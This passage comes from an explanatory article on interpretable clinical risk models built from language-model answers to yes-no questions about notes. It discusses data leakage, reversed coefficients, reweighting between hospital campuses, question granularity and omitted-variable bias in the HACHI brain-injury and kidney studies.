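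| 3 | Loss of consciousness 4.34; history of mild traumatic brain injury 1.41; swelling at the back of the head 1.21; vision changes 1.07; memory intact −0.53 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Loss of consciousness 1.58; altered mental state 0.73; headache 0.25; head trauma 0.08; normal gait −0.22 | 0.91 |

### A score that somebody wrote down

The first run used the default prompts and reached an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the team. One of its questions was "Does the note mention a Glasgow Coma Scale score?" The scale grades consciousness from 3 to 15, where 15 is normal. A yes multiplies the predicted odds of brain injury by exp(1.23), or 3.4, but a child who scores 15 gets the same yes as a child in a coma. The question measures whether somebody recorded a score, which clinicians probably do more often when they are worried about a child.

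This may well help predict injuries in the notes used to fit the regression. But if the hospital later adds a field for the score to its standard template, nearly every child will get a yes, and the predicted risks will rise even though the children are no sicker. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) warns that templated text varies between sites and specialties and changes over time, and suggests that removing it could make models more robust, but this has not been tested at a new hospital.

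The coefficient of 1.10 for "seizure-free" looks like another case of the same fault. It is hard to see why having no seizures would triple a child's odds of brain injury, but a doctor who bothers to write "no seizures" has probably considered a serious injury.

### A bleed that only a scan can show

Another question in the first model was "Does the note mention a brain bleed?" An emergency doctor would see the problem at once, because doctors usually learn of a bleed from the CT scan, and the model is supposed to help decide whether to do that scan. This is data leakage, the use of information that would not be available when the prediction is needed. It differs from concept leakage, in which a value carries information that the question's wording does not express. The team caught the data leakage because they could see it in the question's wording.

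Feng and colleagues found that half of these children had come from another emergency department with a diagnosis or scan results. For others, the notes mentioned scan results even though their timestamps were earlier than the scan. The team attributes this to note-taking patterns at the hospital. For example, a clinician might open a note before the scan and finish it afterwards.

After the team removed both groups, 304 of the 400 cases remained. They did not exclude every transferred child, because Oakland is a referral center and many children arrive there without a scan. The first model's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 on the remaining cases. The formula was the same in both tests, so the drop shows roughly how much the unsuitable patients had inflated the AUC.

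The web page lists wrong predictions first to save the reviewers' time. That is a poor way to find data leakage, because a leaked scan result usually makes the prediction right, which puts the child at the bottom of the list. In this case, the list of questions was more useful for finding the leakage than the list of errors. Looking back on the project in *More Than "Means to an End"*, Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026), several of whom took part in it, suggest that the team might have caught the leakage earlier if its tools had shown everyone when each note was written.

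Inputs chosen by experts can also have this fault. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that even curated clinical variables can act as shortcuts when they stand in for the label.

### Why would a normal score raise the risk?

For the second round, the team told the language model to begin each question with "Does the note mention the patient having" so that the questions would be about the child instead of the paperwork. All five new questions were clinically relevant, and the AUC on patients in the cleaned data was 0.90. But a normal coma score in a child aged two or older had a coefficient of 1.50, which multiplies the predicted odds of brain injury by 4.5, when a normal score should lower them.

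The new wording may not have removed the old fault. A child can get a yes only if somebody recorded a score, while a no covers both abnormal scores and missing ones. These invented figures for 1,000 children show how that can reverse a sign:

| What the note records | Children | Children with a brain injury | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal score | 400 | 160 (40%) | Yes |
| An abnormal score | 50 | 45 (90%) | No |
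| No score | 550 | 110 (20%) | No |

Among children with a recorded score, a normal score clearly indicates lower risk. Yet the risk is 40% after a yes and 26% (155 out of 600) after a no, because most children with a no were never scored, as nobody was worried enough about them. In a formula with only this question, the coefficient would be 0.65. The actual question was even harder to interpret because every one-year-old also got a no.

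Asking about the abnormal finding avoids the reversal. In the same example, the risk is 90% if the note mentions an abnormal score and 28% otherwise. Questions about normal findings are prone to the reversal because a yes requires someone to have checked and recorded the result. The final model still includes one such question, about normal gait. Its coefficient of −0.22 has the expected sign but may understate how reassuring a normal gait is.

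### Making the signs agree with expectations

To correct the odd sign, the team required each candidate question from the third round on to have a coefficient whose sign matched the one the language model predicted from medical knowledge, as well as a good AUC. The AUC stayed at 0.90, and all five coefficients then had the signs a clinician would expect.

Such a rule is reasonable because, with a few hundred patients, a coefficient can get the wrong sign by chance, and doctors are unlikely to trust a formula in which a normal examination counts against the child. The rule also did not lower the AUC here, which suggests that sensible questions were available that predicted equally well.

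But the rule discards questions that look wrong without fixing the cause. If the reversed sign came from which patients get a coma score, that pattern is still in the notes and can affect other questions, such as the one about intact memory. The rule also removes a warning for the reviewers, who investigated the data in the first round because something in the list looked wrong.

The rule also doesn't catch data leakage. "Brain bleed" would have passed because its coefficient was large and positive, as any doctor or language model would expect. The third model's question about a history of mild traumatic brain injury may have the same problem. A language model could answer yes because the patient had a concussion two years ago or because the note already names the current injury, and the coefficient of 1.41 has the expected sign either way. Someone would have to read the notes with yes answers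 to find out which it is.

The rule can also reject a correct coefficient when questions overlap. If a language model is asked whether a finding raises or lowers risk, its answer will probably reflect that finding alone. The coefficient also depends on the other questions in the formula, so its sign can differ from the model's answer and still be correct.

### One good campus and one poor one

After the third round the questions looked reasonable, so the team checked whether the formula worked equally well at both campuses. Its AUC was 0.93 in Oakland but 0.71 at Mission Bay.

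The formula's AUC of 0.71 at Mission Bay had little effect on the overall AUC of 0.90, because few of the pairs of injured and uninjured children used to calculate the overall figure came entirely from Mission Bay. The dataset had three Oakland children for each child from Mission Bay. If that ratio held in both groups, 9/16 of the pairs would consist of two Oakland children, 6/16 would have one child from each campus, and only 1/16 would consist of two Mission Bay children. Even if the formula had been no better than guessing at Mission Bay, with an AUC of 0.5, the overall AUC would have dropped by only about 0.013, as long as the other pairs' results stayed the same.

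The readable formula helped the team find a likely cause. The question about loss of consciousness dominated the model, with a coefficient of 4.34, and it separated injured from uninjured children well in Oakland but not at Mission Bay. Feng and colleagues consider this difference clinically plausible because Oakland is a trauma referral center that receives more severely injured and more selectively referred children, while Mission Bay sees a broader mix.

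For the fourth round, the team weighted the patients so that both campuses counted equally in the regression and in the choice of questions. With three Oakland patients to every one from Mission Bay, each Mission Bay child counts three times as much as an Oakland child. The AUC at Mission Bay rose to 0.86, while Oakland's stayed at 0.93. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because only a small part of the test set came from Mission Bay. The team reported an AUC of 0.80 for that campus when it first released its results in January 2026 and 0.86 in the version published in June.

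Sivaraman and colleagues say the reweighting was a decision about fairness that no purely automated system would have made. That seems too strong, since a program could easily compare campuses and adjust the weights if somebody set it up to do so. But people had to decide to compare campuses and to weight them equally. They could also have fitted a separate formula for each campus, which would suit the paper's argument that hospitals should build models for their local patients.

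The reweighting changed the formula far more than it changed the AUC, which was 0.90 in one model and 0.91 in the other. The coefficient for loss of consciousness fell from 4.34 to 1.58, so the odds ratio fell from 77 to 4.9. The other four questions also changed, as did the wording of this one (the fourth version says "unconsciousness"), so the whole drop can't be attributed to the weights. Still, a doctor who read the third model would have formed a very different idea of how alarming this symptom is than one who read the fourth.

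The question about head trauma, which gets a yes for 95% of the children, puzzled the team at first. When the reviewers read the answers, they found that the other 5% were mostly unclear cases, such as an abandoned child or one with no reliable account of what happened. The answer therefore partly reflects whether anybody knows the child's history. The question has a coefficient of 0.08, so it hardly affects the prediction, and it takes up one of only five places in the model.

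### How good was the final model?

Feng and colleagues compared the models with PECARN, whose items a language model extracted from the same notes, and with a one-shot list of risk factors from OpenEvidence. They chose a cutoff for each model that would give a sensitivity of about 90%, meaning that it flags about 90% of the injured children. Specificity is the share of uninjured children the model does not flag, and the last column gives its 95% interval.

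| Model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECARN, from the notes | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.00 to 0.61 |
| One-shot list | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| Round 1 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.15 to 0.91 |
| Round 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
| Round 3 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.33 to 0.89 |
| Round 4 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.55 to 0.88 |

The specificities matter more to a doctor than the AUCs. The first model has a higher AUC than the one-shot list, but using it at this cutoff would send more uninjured children for scans. From the first round to the last, the AUC rose by only 0.03, while the specificity rose from 0.48 to 0.81.

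The intervals are so wide that the ranking of the models is uncertain. This is partly because five yes-no answers can produce at most 32 different risk scores, which leaves few places to put a cutoff. A small change in the sample can move the cutoff to the next score, where the model may flag many more children or even all of them.

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 138 injured and 187 uninjured children. In such a set, the final model would flag 36 uninjured children and miss 13 injured ones, while PECARN would flag 83 and miss eight. An AUC of 0.90 in a test set of this size has a margin of error of about 0.04. Comparing models on the same children gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but a gain of 0.03 over three rounds is still weak evidence of improvement.

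The comparison is also somewhat unfair to PECARN. The rule is meant to identify children at very low risk of a clinically important brain injury, but this study counted any diagnosis of traumatic brain injury. A doctor using PECARN also examines the child, while the language model had to find the same items in notes that may not mention them. The final model may be better at predicting a diagnosis from notes, but the study doesn't show that it would be a safer way to decide which children to scan.

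### How much of this was due to the reviewers?

Review is easiest to justify where the team found a specific fault. For example, the presence of a brain bleed should not help decide who gets a scan to look for one, and that is clear without a statistical test. It is harder to establish whether the review also improved the predictions.

The first round's 0.92 can't be compared with the later figures because the patients changed. The 0.88 on the cleaned set of patients is a better starting point, but its formula's coefficients were fitted to the contaminated data. Refitting them to the cleaned set might have closed some of the gap to 0.90. In the second round the team changed the prompts and the patients together, so the effect of the new wording is unknown. The team also didn't run a comparison in which the search continued for four rounds without advice.

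Another weakness is that the reviewers saw the held-out performance after each round. A test set gives an unbiased estimate only if nobody uses it to make decisions. A team that sees a low AUC at one campus, changes the method and tests again on the same patients will tend to overestimate how well the method works. Four rounds allow far less overestimation than hundreds would. In the kidney study, the team could also check its model on patients from a later period, but it reports no such check for the brain-injury model.

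Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the team's expertise and say future work should examine whether different teams would get similar results. To address this, they provide prompt templates and a checklist of common failures in the data, the questions, the outcome and the evaluation. They also varied the writing style of the prompts and found that it mattered little compared with the uncertainty from the small samples.

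The checklist should help other teams look for leaked scan results and gaps between sites, but because it grew out of these case studies, it is less likely to cover faults that the original team never noticed. The test of writing style addresses a different concern. Two clinicians may harmlessly phrase the same advice differently, but one of them may also miss the problem.

Both campuses belong to the same hospital, and the reviewers came from the institution that supplied the notes. They knew its referral patterns, which an outside team would have had to discover. Feng and colleagues say that the formulas need prospective tests, on new patients as they arrive, and studies of whether clinicians can use them. According to UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026), the researchers plan to test the models in real clinical settings. Sivaraman and colleagues say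 that the evidence that expert review improves such work is preliminary and that the benefit is still difficult to measure.

### The time it takes

The team spent one to two hours reviewing and giving feedback in each round, and the two HACHI studies needed three or four rounds. UCSF says the total was less than eight hours, compared with a process that often takes months. That total evidently leaves out collecting the notes, removing unsuitable patients and changing the code. If all five members of the brain-injury team attended every session, four rounds took 20 to 40 hours of staff time.

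Feng and colleagues simplified the search so that it ran two to three times as fast as BC-LLM, to shorten the wait between sessions. But reviewers still can't correct a badly worded question directly. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that users can edit the general prompts but not the individual definitions, so they have to change the prompts and hope that the next run produces a better question.

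A four-round HACHI review takes four to eight hours, and some clinicians can't spare that much time. *When the Domain Expert Has No Time* (Kothari, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at a public hospital in San Francisco whose 23 inpatient social workers spend over 300 hours a week reading patients' records. The social workers wanted a language model to summarize each patient's social needs, such as housing and food, but could meet the developers for only an hour every few weeks. At one hour every three weeks, a HACHI review would take three to six months.

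The task was to extract information rather than predict an outcome, but it also depended on clear definitions of what to look for in notes. The first attempts failed. After watching the social workers, the data scientists wrote prompts by themselves but still didn't understand what the job required. The social workers described their needs in terms too general for the data scientists to turn into precise instructions, and had time to annotate only a few notes.

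The team then split the summary into 15 items and recruited clinicians and clinical researchers with some data science experience as go-betweens. The data scientists drafted the definitions from old notes and training materials for new social workers. The go-betweens annotated a small set of notes using the same instructions given to the language model, which exposed unclear definitions. Only the disputes they could not settle went to the social workers, who also found that some of the training materials were out of date.

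This saved the experts' time but changed what the system looked for. Recognizing violence between partners or family members took professional judgment that only the social workers had, and they had no time to check the answers. The team therefore replaced that item with the broader "safety concerns", which everyone could check. A vocabulary built this way tends to include concepts that the available reviewers can check, and a reader who sees only the final list will not know which distinctions the team dropped.

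A second language model checked whether the first one's answers were correct. It marked 77% of them correct with the first prompts and 95% with the last. In a final check on 85 notes, the go-betweens and data scientists agreed with the system's answers 89% of the time. They agreed with one another at the same rate, but only about a tenth of the notes had more than one annotator.

However, the automatic judge approved far too many answers on two items. It approved 99% of the answers about the patient's contacts and 92% of those about the reason for the consultation, while the human annotators agreed with only 72% and 65%. Kothari and colleagues conclude that such a judge is useful for tracking progress but can't replace human review. The judge also checks only whether an answer fits the note. "Brain bleed" would have passed that test because the notes did mention the bleeds.

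## How specific should each question be?

In HACHI's kidney study, the reviewers asked for narrower questions after the first round and for better-defined ones after the second, which is a different request. "Does the note mention the patient being over 50?" is broad because it applies to many surgical patients, but it is clear because two readers will rarely disagree about the answer. A question about "an unusually slow recovery from a previous bowel operation" is narrow but vague. Granularity means only how broad or narrow a question is. It determines how many patients get a yes, how alike those patients are, and how precisely a regression can estimate the question's coefficient.

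### A ladder of questions about the heart

The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. In an invented example, 4% of surgical patients have heart failure with an ejection fraction below 40%, another 4% have heart failure with an ejection fraction of 40% or higher, and 22% have a milder heart problem, such as a murmur. The risk of kidney injury is 32% in the first group, 28% in the second, 11% in the third and 10% in everyone else. The table compares three formulas that each use one question, always answered correctly. The 95% margins of error assume 1,000 patients.

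| Does the patient have ... | Prevalence | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no | Coefficient | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any heart problem? | 30% | 16.1% | 10.0% | 0.54 ± 0.39 | 0.56 |
| heart failure? | 8% | 30.0% | 10.2% | 1.32 ± 0.52 | 0.57 |
| an ejection fraction below 40%? | 4% | 32.0% | 11.0% | 1.34 ± 0.69 | 0.54 |

The broad question gives a patient with a murmur and a patient with severe heart failure the same risk of 16%, which is too high for the first and about half the true risk for the second. The narrowest question is the clearest because it asks about a number and a cutoff. But its coefficient is hardly larger than the one for heart failure and has a wider margin of error, and half of the patients with heart failure get a no. A search that selects by AUC would choose the middle question here, but it might choose one of the others if the risks were different.

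The best level of specificity also depends on the patients. When Feng and colleagues used BC-LLM to predict readmission, all the patients had heart failure, so asking about heart failure would not have distinguished between them. A question about heart failure with a reduced ejection fraction appeared in 47% of the final models, but one about "a complex medical history" appeared in 59%, so the search did not always select the more specific questions.

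### What a rare yes costs

A regression estimates a coefficient by comparing patients who got a yes with patients who got a no, so it needs plenty of both. If the prevalence is p, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p). This is largest when half the patients get a yes, and zero when everyone gets the same answer. For a small coefficient on a question unrelated to the others, the standard error is roughly

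1 / √(n · q(1 − q) · p(1 − p))

where n is the number of patients and q is the share who have the outcome. The table uses the kidney study's numbers, with 1,600 patients and q = 0.5.

| Prevalence | p(1 − p) | 95% margin of error of the coefficient | Patients needed for a margin of ±0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | ±0.20 | 1,600 |
| 13% | 0.113 | ±0.29 | about 3,500 |
| 5% | 0.048 | ±0.45 | about 8,400 |

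If a question has a prevalence of 5% and a true odds ratio of 2, its estimated odds ratio could easily fall anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1. Overlap with other questions widens this range further.

Questions that rarely get a yes are also a problem outside medicine. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write yes-no questions at four levels, from 213 broad ones to 13,914 narrow ones. It represented each text by its answers and tested whether texts that people judged similar also had similar answers. When a yes required a probability above 0.7, broad questions tended to do better than the same number of narrow ones, especially when there were few questions, because nearly all the answers to the narrow ones were no. With a cutoff of 0.3, the level made little difference.

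However, Oda and colleagues picked the narrow questions at random, while methods like HACHI search for the few that predict the outcome. Their result is therefore more relevant to question lists written without looking at the data.

Language models can also write questions that are too generic. According to *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024), they often do, and many of their questions get a yes for almost every text. The paper's remedy is to show the language model texts from one group alongside closely related texts from other groups, and to ask for questions that get a yes only for the first group. A program then scores each question by the share of yeses inside the group minus the share outside it.

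### Three rounds of the kidney study

Feng and colleagues drew their 800 cases and 800 controls at random from a university hospital's general surgery patients between January 2016 and March 2024. They defined kidney injury as a rise in blood creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Creatinine had to rise by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours of surgery, or to at least 1.5 times the last preoperative level within seven days. About three quarters of the cases were in the mildest of three stages.

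The language model read only the anesthesiologist's preoperative note. The team, an anesthesiologist, a data analyst and two data scientists, chose to use ten questions because the Kheterpal model, the best-known readable score for these patients, has 11 items. To see whether the results would last, they also tested each model on patients from April to December 2024.

| Model | What the team changed | AUC, first period | AUC, later period |
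|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Default prompts, patient characteristics only | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Round 2 | Surgical factors, narrower concepts, suggestions from the anesthesiologist | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Round 3 | Definitions with examples, medications | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Kheterpal model | | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.67 |
| One-shot list of 30 questions | | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The first round found known risk factors, such as diabetes and renal impairment, but nothing about the operation. In that round, low hematocrit, a sign of anemia, had a coefficient of −1.01, so it lowered the predicted risk of kidney injury, although doctors generally think that anemia raises it.

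In the second round, four of the ten questions were about the surgery, and this new category probably explains most of the improvement. The request for narrower concepts had mixed results. "Chronic kidney disease" replaced "renal impairment", and "sepsis" replaced "a systemic infection". But the even broader "heart disease" replaced "cardiac dysfunction", and "a respiratory condition" was also added.

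The Kheterpal model did about equally well whether a language model extracted its items from the notes or the team took them from the hospital's structured records. The comparison probably favors HACHI because HACHI's coefficients were fitted to this hospital's patients, while the Kheterpal model came from a national dataset.

These are the final ten questions. The last column is the size of the coefficient times √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of the answers. It shows how far a question typically spreads patients apart in log-odds.

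| Question about | Examples in the wording | Prevalence | Coefficient | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major or high-risk surgery | Major abdominal surgery, expected blood loss over 500 mL | 40% | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Minimally invasive surgery | Laparoscopic or robotic-assisted procedures | 41% | −0.74 | 0.36 |
| Chronic kidney disease | A history of the disease, elevated creatinine | 13% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
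| Tachycardia (a fast heartbeat) | Heart rate over 100, palpitations | 16% | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Urgent or emergency surgery | Requiring immediate attention | 21% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Sleep apnea | Witnessed apnea, use of a CPAP breathing machine | 20% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Active systemic infection | Sepsis, bacteremia, needing therapeutic antibiotics | 7% | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Obesity | High BMI, overweight status | 32% | 0.39 | 0.18 |
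| Heart failure | Reduced ejection fraction, past exacerbations | 8% | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Hypertension | High blood pressure, antihypertensive medication | 54% | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Chronic kidney disease has the largest coefficient, but the question about major surgery does more to separate patients because the answer is yes for many more of them. A reader who ranks the questions by coefficient alone will overrate those rarely answered yes. The prevalences come from a dataset in which half the patients developed kidney injury, so most of the risk factors are probably less common among surgical patients in general.

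### Did the definitions improve the predictions?

Feng and colleagues suggest that the AUC rose in the third round because precise definitions made the extracted answers less variable. That is plausible, but the study provides little evidence for it. The increase was only 0.03, and an AUC in this range would have a margin of error of about 0.04 even with 400 patients of each kind in the validation set. On the later patients, the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.76.

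The team also told the language model to consider home medications in the same round. None of the final questions is mainly about a drug, but drugs appear among the examples. Tachycardia, sleep apnea, urgent surgery, obesity and hypertension were missing from the second list, so half of the final questions cover new topics rather than define old ones better. The team does not report whether annotators, human or machine, agreed more often after the change, although the explanation depends on that.

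A direct test would keep the second round's ten topics, add definitions, annotate the same notes again and refit the formula. The closest evidence, from studies discussed earlier, is mixed. A prompt with fuller explanations gave a higher AUC in the Dutch appendicitis study, but definitions barely changed GPT-4's accuracy in the dementia study.

### Would two clinicians give the same answer?

A better argument for precise questions, which does not depend on the AUC, is that they may help clinicians agree on the answers. After the second round, the team worried most that two clinicians answering the questions themselves might give different answers for the same patient. A threshold such as an expected blood loss of over 500 mL gives them something specific to check when they decide whether an operation is high-risk.

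However, every definition in the final model is a list of examples after "e.g.", which gives some cases that count but doesn't set a boundary. Some of the examples make the question less clear. Doctors define obesity as a BMI of 30 or more and overweight as a BMI of 25 to 30, so the example "overweight status" contradicts the word it is meant to explain. Another example, palpitations, is a sensation that people can have with a normal heart rate.

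The note for the invented patient awaiting a hemicolectomy lists lisinopril but does not mention hypertension. Doctors also prescribe lisinopril for heart failure and kidney disease. A clinician who goes by the word "hypertension" will answer no, while one who goes by the example "antihypertensive medication use" will answer yes, and a yes multiplies the patient's predicted odds by 1.4. The question could instead read "Does the note state a diagnosis of hypertension? A drug alone does not count." That would remove the ambiguity, but it would miss patients whose doctors recorded only the drug.

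### The wording rules and the questions that break them

The table lists the four wording rules that BC-LLM and HACHI share, alongside questions that HACHI learned in its two studies. The published HACHI prompts are from the first round of the brain-injury study, so the kidney study's prompts may differ in detail.

| Rule | Example of a bad question in the prompt | Learned questions that break the rule or come close |
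|---|---|---|
| Don't join two different concepts | "having an infection or being elderly" | Chronic kidney disease, with "a history of CKD or elevated creatinine levels" as examples |
| Avoid questions that almost always get a yes | "being hospitalized" | Head trauma |
| Define what yes and no mean | "experiencing difficulty" | A neurological event; a respiratory condition |
| Don't repeat or reverse an existing question (over 95% agreement or disagreement) | Homelessness, when housing insecurity is already in the model | Renal impairment and "no kidney disease" |

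The kidney question works as a union because creatinine can also rise during a short illness, such as severe dehydration, so a yes can mean either chronic disease or a test result that may be temporary. The second example also overlaps with the definition of the outcome. A patient whose creatinine starts at 1.9 mg/dL meets the 0.3 mg/dL criterion with a rise of 16%, while one who starts at 0.8 mg/dL needs a rise of 38%. Part of the coefficient of 1.05 may come from this difference. Still, the union is useful because it can pick up patients with undiagnosed kidney disease.

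Because 95% of patients have head trauma, the answers to that question vary as little as answers about a condition that only 5% have. The rules don't exclude questions that almost always get a no, although these are as hard for a regression to use as questions that almost always get a yes. The head trauma question appears word for word in the sample answer at the end of HACHI's prompt for the initial list. If the later prompts kept that sample, the language model may have copied the question from it.

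"Renal impairment" and "no kidney disease" are not exact opposites, because a note that doesn't mention the kidneys gets a no to both. Together they separate patients with a recorded problem, patients whose doctor recorded that there was none, and patients with nothing on record. This distinction is useful, but it takes up two of the ten questions.

The 95% rule does not work well for rare conditions. If two conditions each affect 2% of patients, the answers will agree for at least 96% of patients, even if the conditions are unrelated. Correlation would be a better test. In both systems the rules are only instructions to the language model, but a program could check prevalence and overlap from the existing answers. Someone would still have to read the questions to find unions and undefined terms.

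### How far should a finding be split?

The rule against unions leaves open how small a concept should be. Researchers who use language models to split radiology reports and clinical notes into single statements face the same decision, and they have made it differently. A prompt in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) splits "There is a dense consolidation in the left lower lobe" into five facts, including separate ones for "dense" and "on the left". The prompt in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) also limits each item to one finding but keeps side, severity and size with the finding, so the same sentence would remain one item. *RadMatch* (2026) treats one disease process as one finding, and *ReportQA* (2026) does not allow several anatomical structures in one item.

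The five-fact version is a poor fit for a bottleneck model. A patient with a dense consolidation on the right and a faint one on the left would get a yes for "dense" and a yes for "on the left", the same two answers as a patient with one dense consolidation on the left. It seems better to ask about one finding per question and add a qualifier only if it changes the risk, as a reduced ejection fraction might.

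A single finding can serve as a question. *IP-CRR* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2025) collects facts from a large set of chest x-ray reports and selects the most informative ones. Flan-T5 then checks whether each fact is present in a new report, and a classifier predicts the disease from the answers.

But a specific finding isn't necessarily a relevant one. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) extracted 376,194 single observations from CT reports and used them to examine models that predict 221 diagnoses from the scans. One phrase about calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and depression. Calcium builds up with age, so the phrase was probably a proxy for age. For 86 diagnoses, the researchers then allowed only observations that clinicians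 had specified as evidence. The average AUC was 0.751 with this restriction and 0.741 without it. These models use images, but a precisely worded question about a note could also be a proxy for age.

### Asking broad and narrow questions together

A formula can include questions at more than one level. If we ask both of the first two questions about the invented heart patients, "any heart problem" gets a coefficient of 0.11 and "heart failure" gets 1.24, so nearly all of the 0.54 for the broad question came from heart failure. Including both questions takes up a second place on the list, and a reader has to add the two coefficients to get the effect of heart failure.

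Most work on such hierarchies uses images. In *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), the broad concepts that apply to an image determine which narrow ones the model may use. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) starts with broad labels such as "contains vegetables" and looks for narrower concepts, such as "contains onions", in a neural network's internal representation. A user can correct either level, and marking onions as present also marks vegetables as present. In a study, 20 participants agreed only 55% of the time that an image showed the narrow concept the method had assigned to it.

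The method needs the network's internal numbers, so it can't split a language model's plain yes-or-no answer. Its consistency rule would still apply to notes, though. If the language model answers yes when asked about heart failure but no when asked about any heart problem, a program can flag the contradiction.

For text, Oda and colleagues match each narrow question to a broader one that it should imply, so that a reader has fewer questions to look at. At many pairs of levels, an automatic test found that more than 67% of the narrow questions implied their broader match, so many matches could still be poor. In an example about low blood pressure, the method replaces a question about "health or medical conditions" with one about "physical or anatomical concepts", which isn't a broader version of it. In a risk formula, a replacement like this would mislabel a coefficient.

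A decision tree uses the levels of specificity differently, because it can reserve a narrow question for patients whose earlier answers make it relevant. Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) build such trees for text in *ACT* and illustrate them with the diagnosis of tuberculosis from patients' descriptions of their symptoms. At each branch, a language model rewords a yes-no question several times, using feedback on misclassified texts, and the program keeps the version that best separates the two outcomes. But each follow-up question applies to fewer patients. If 13% of 1,600 patients get a yes to the first question, 208 are left for the second, and if 13% of those get a yes, only 27 are left for the third.

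## How many questions are needed, and what happens when one is missing?

A ten-question model lacks the information an eleventh question would have added, so its predictions may be less accurate. The omission can also distort the ten coefficients, as when kidney disease was a proxy for age among the simulated heart patients.

### A missing question changes the others

Suppose patients with neither diabetes nor chronic kidney disease have a 5% risk of kidney injury, diabetes adds 10 percentage points, and chronic kidney disease adds 20. Chronic kidney disease is more common among patients with diabetes, but the hospital asks only about diabetes.

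| | Share with kidney disease | Risk without kidney disease | Risk with kidney disease | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 60% | 15% | 35% | 27% |
| No diabetes | 10% | 5% | 25% | 7% |

The hospital sees a difference of 20 points between patients with and without diabetes, which is twice the true effect. The regression has made no mistake, since patients with diabetes really do have a risk 20 points higher on average. But half of that difference comes from a condition that the formula doesn't mention. In a linear formula with one included and one missing concept,

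apparent effect = b1 + b2·d

where b1 is the effect of the included concept, b2 is the effect of the missing one, and d is how much more common the missing concept is among patients with a yes. Here that gives 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.20.

Econometricians call the second term omitted-variable bias. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that if the formula contains other questions, d is the difference that remains after adjusting for them. Adding a question about high creatinine would therefore bring the diabetes coefficient closer to 0.10, but the creatinine coefficient would then include much of the effect of kidney disease.

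The bias can also reverse a coefficient's sign. With b2 = −0.30 and the same d, the apparent effect would be −0.05, so a harmful concept would look protective. This may be why low hematocrit had a negative coefficient in the first round of the kidney study, when the list had no questions about the operation, but the published results aren't enough to confirm it.

*Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023) gives two conditions for this bias: the missing variable must help predict the outcome, and it must be correlated with an included one. In a linear formula, leaving out an uncorrelated concept reduces accuracy but doesn't bias the other coefficients. In logistic regression, it can still change them. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives an example in which a treatment has an odds ratio of 5 in each of two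 equally large groups of patients. The trial assigns the treatment at random, so it is unrelated to the group, but leaving the group out of the model lowers the odds ratio to 4.1.

Both numbers are correct. The 5 compares treated and untreated patients within the same group, while the 4.1 compares all treated patients with all untreated ones. A reader can interpret either number only by knowing which other variables were in the model. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) also describes this dependence. For the logistic models in this field, b1 + b2·d is therefore only a rough guide.

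A researcher who suspects a question is missing can have the language model answer it for every note, refit the formula and see how far the other coefficients move. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the same comparison for ordinary regression, where the change in the coefficients should match the omitted-variable bias formula. This check can't reveal a missing question that nobody has thought of.

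### A lung diagnosis without the x-ray

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe form of lung failure in which fluid leaks into the air sacs. To diagnose it, doctors look for opacities in both lungs on a chest image and check that heart failure doesn't fully explain them. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, describes a bottleneck model whose first set of concepts covered neither point.

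The data came from 1,953 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, all with respiratory failure. An expert clinician reviewed their records and decided that 1,030 had ARDS. The first vocabulary had 14 concepts computed from structured data. Twelve were scores for how badly the lungs, circulation, kidneys and nervous system were failing, and two described existing lung disease. A patient whose lungs had filled with fluid because of heart failure could have much the same scores as one with ARDS.

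The researchers added eight yes-no questions, which a Llama 3 model answered from the notes. It used discharge summaries to answer the questions about pneumonia, aspiration (inhaled stomach contents or food), pancreatitis, cardiac arrest, lung injury from a transfusion, and the overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS. It used radiology reports for the question about infiltrates (cloudy areas) in both lungs. For heart failure, it read the heart ultrasound reports first, then the discharge summary if those reports didn't mention it. The model read long documents in chunks, and a yes from any chunk counted as a yes for the patient.

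Accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.79 and the AUC from 0.69 to 0.78, which Narain and colleagues describe as a gain of up to 10%. A plain logistic regression gained about as much from the same eight answers, so the improvement came from the added information, not the network's design. The researchers also tried adding one note concept at a time.

| Concepts added from the notes | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
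| None | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pneumonia | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Overall impression of ARDS | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Heart failure | 0.70 | 0.75 |
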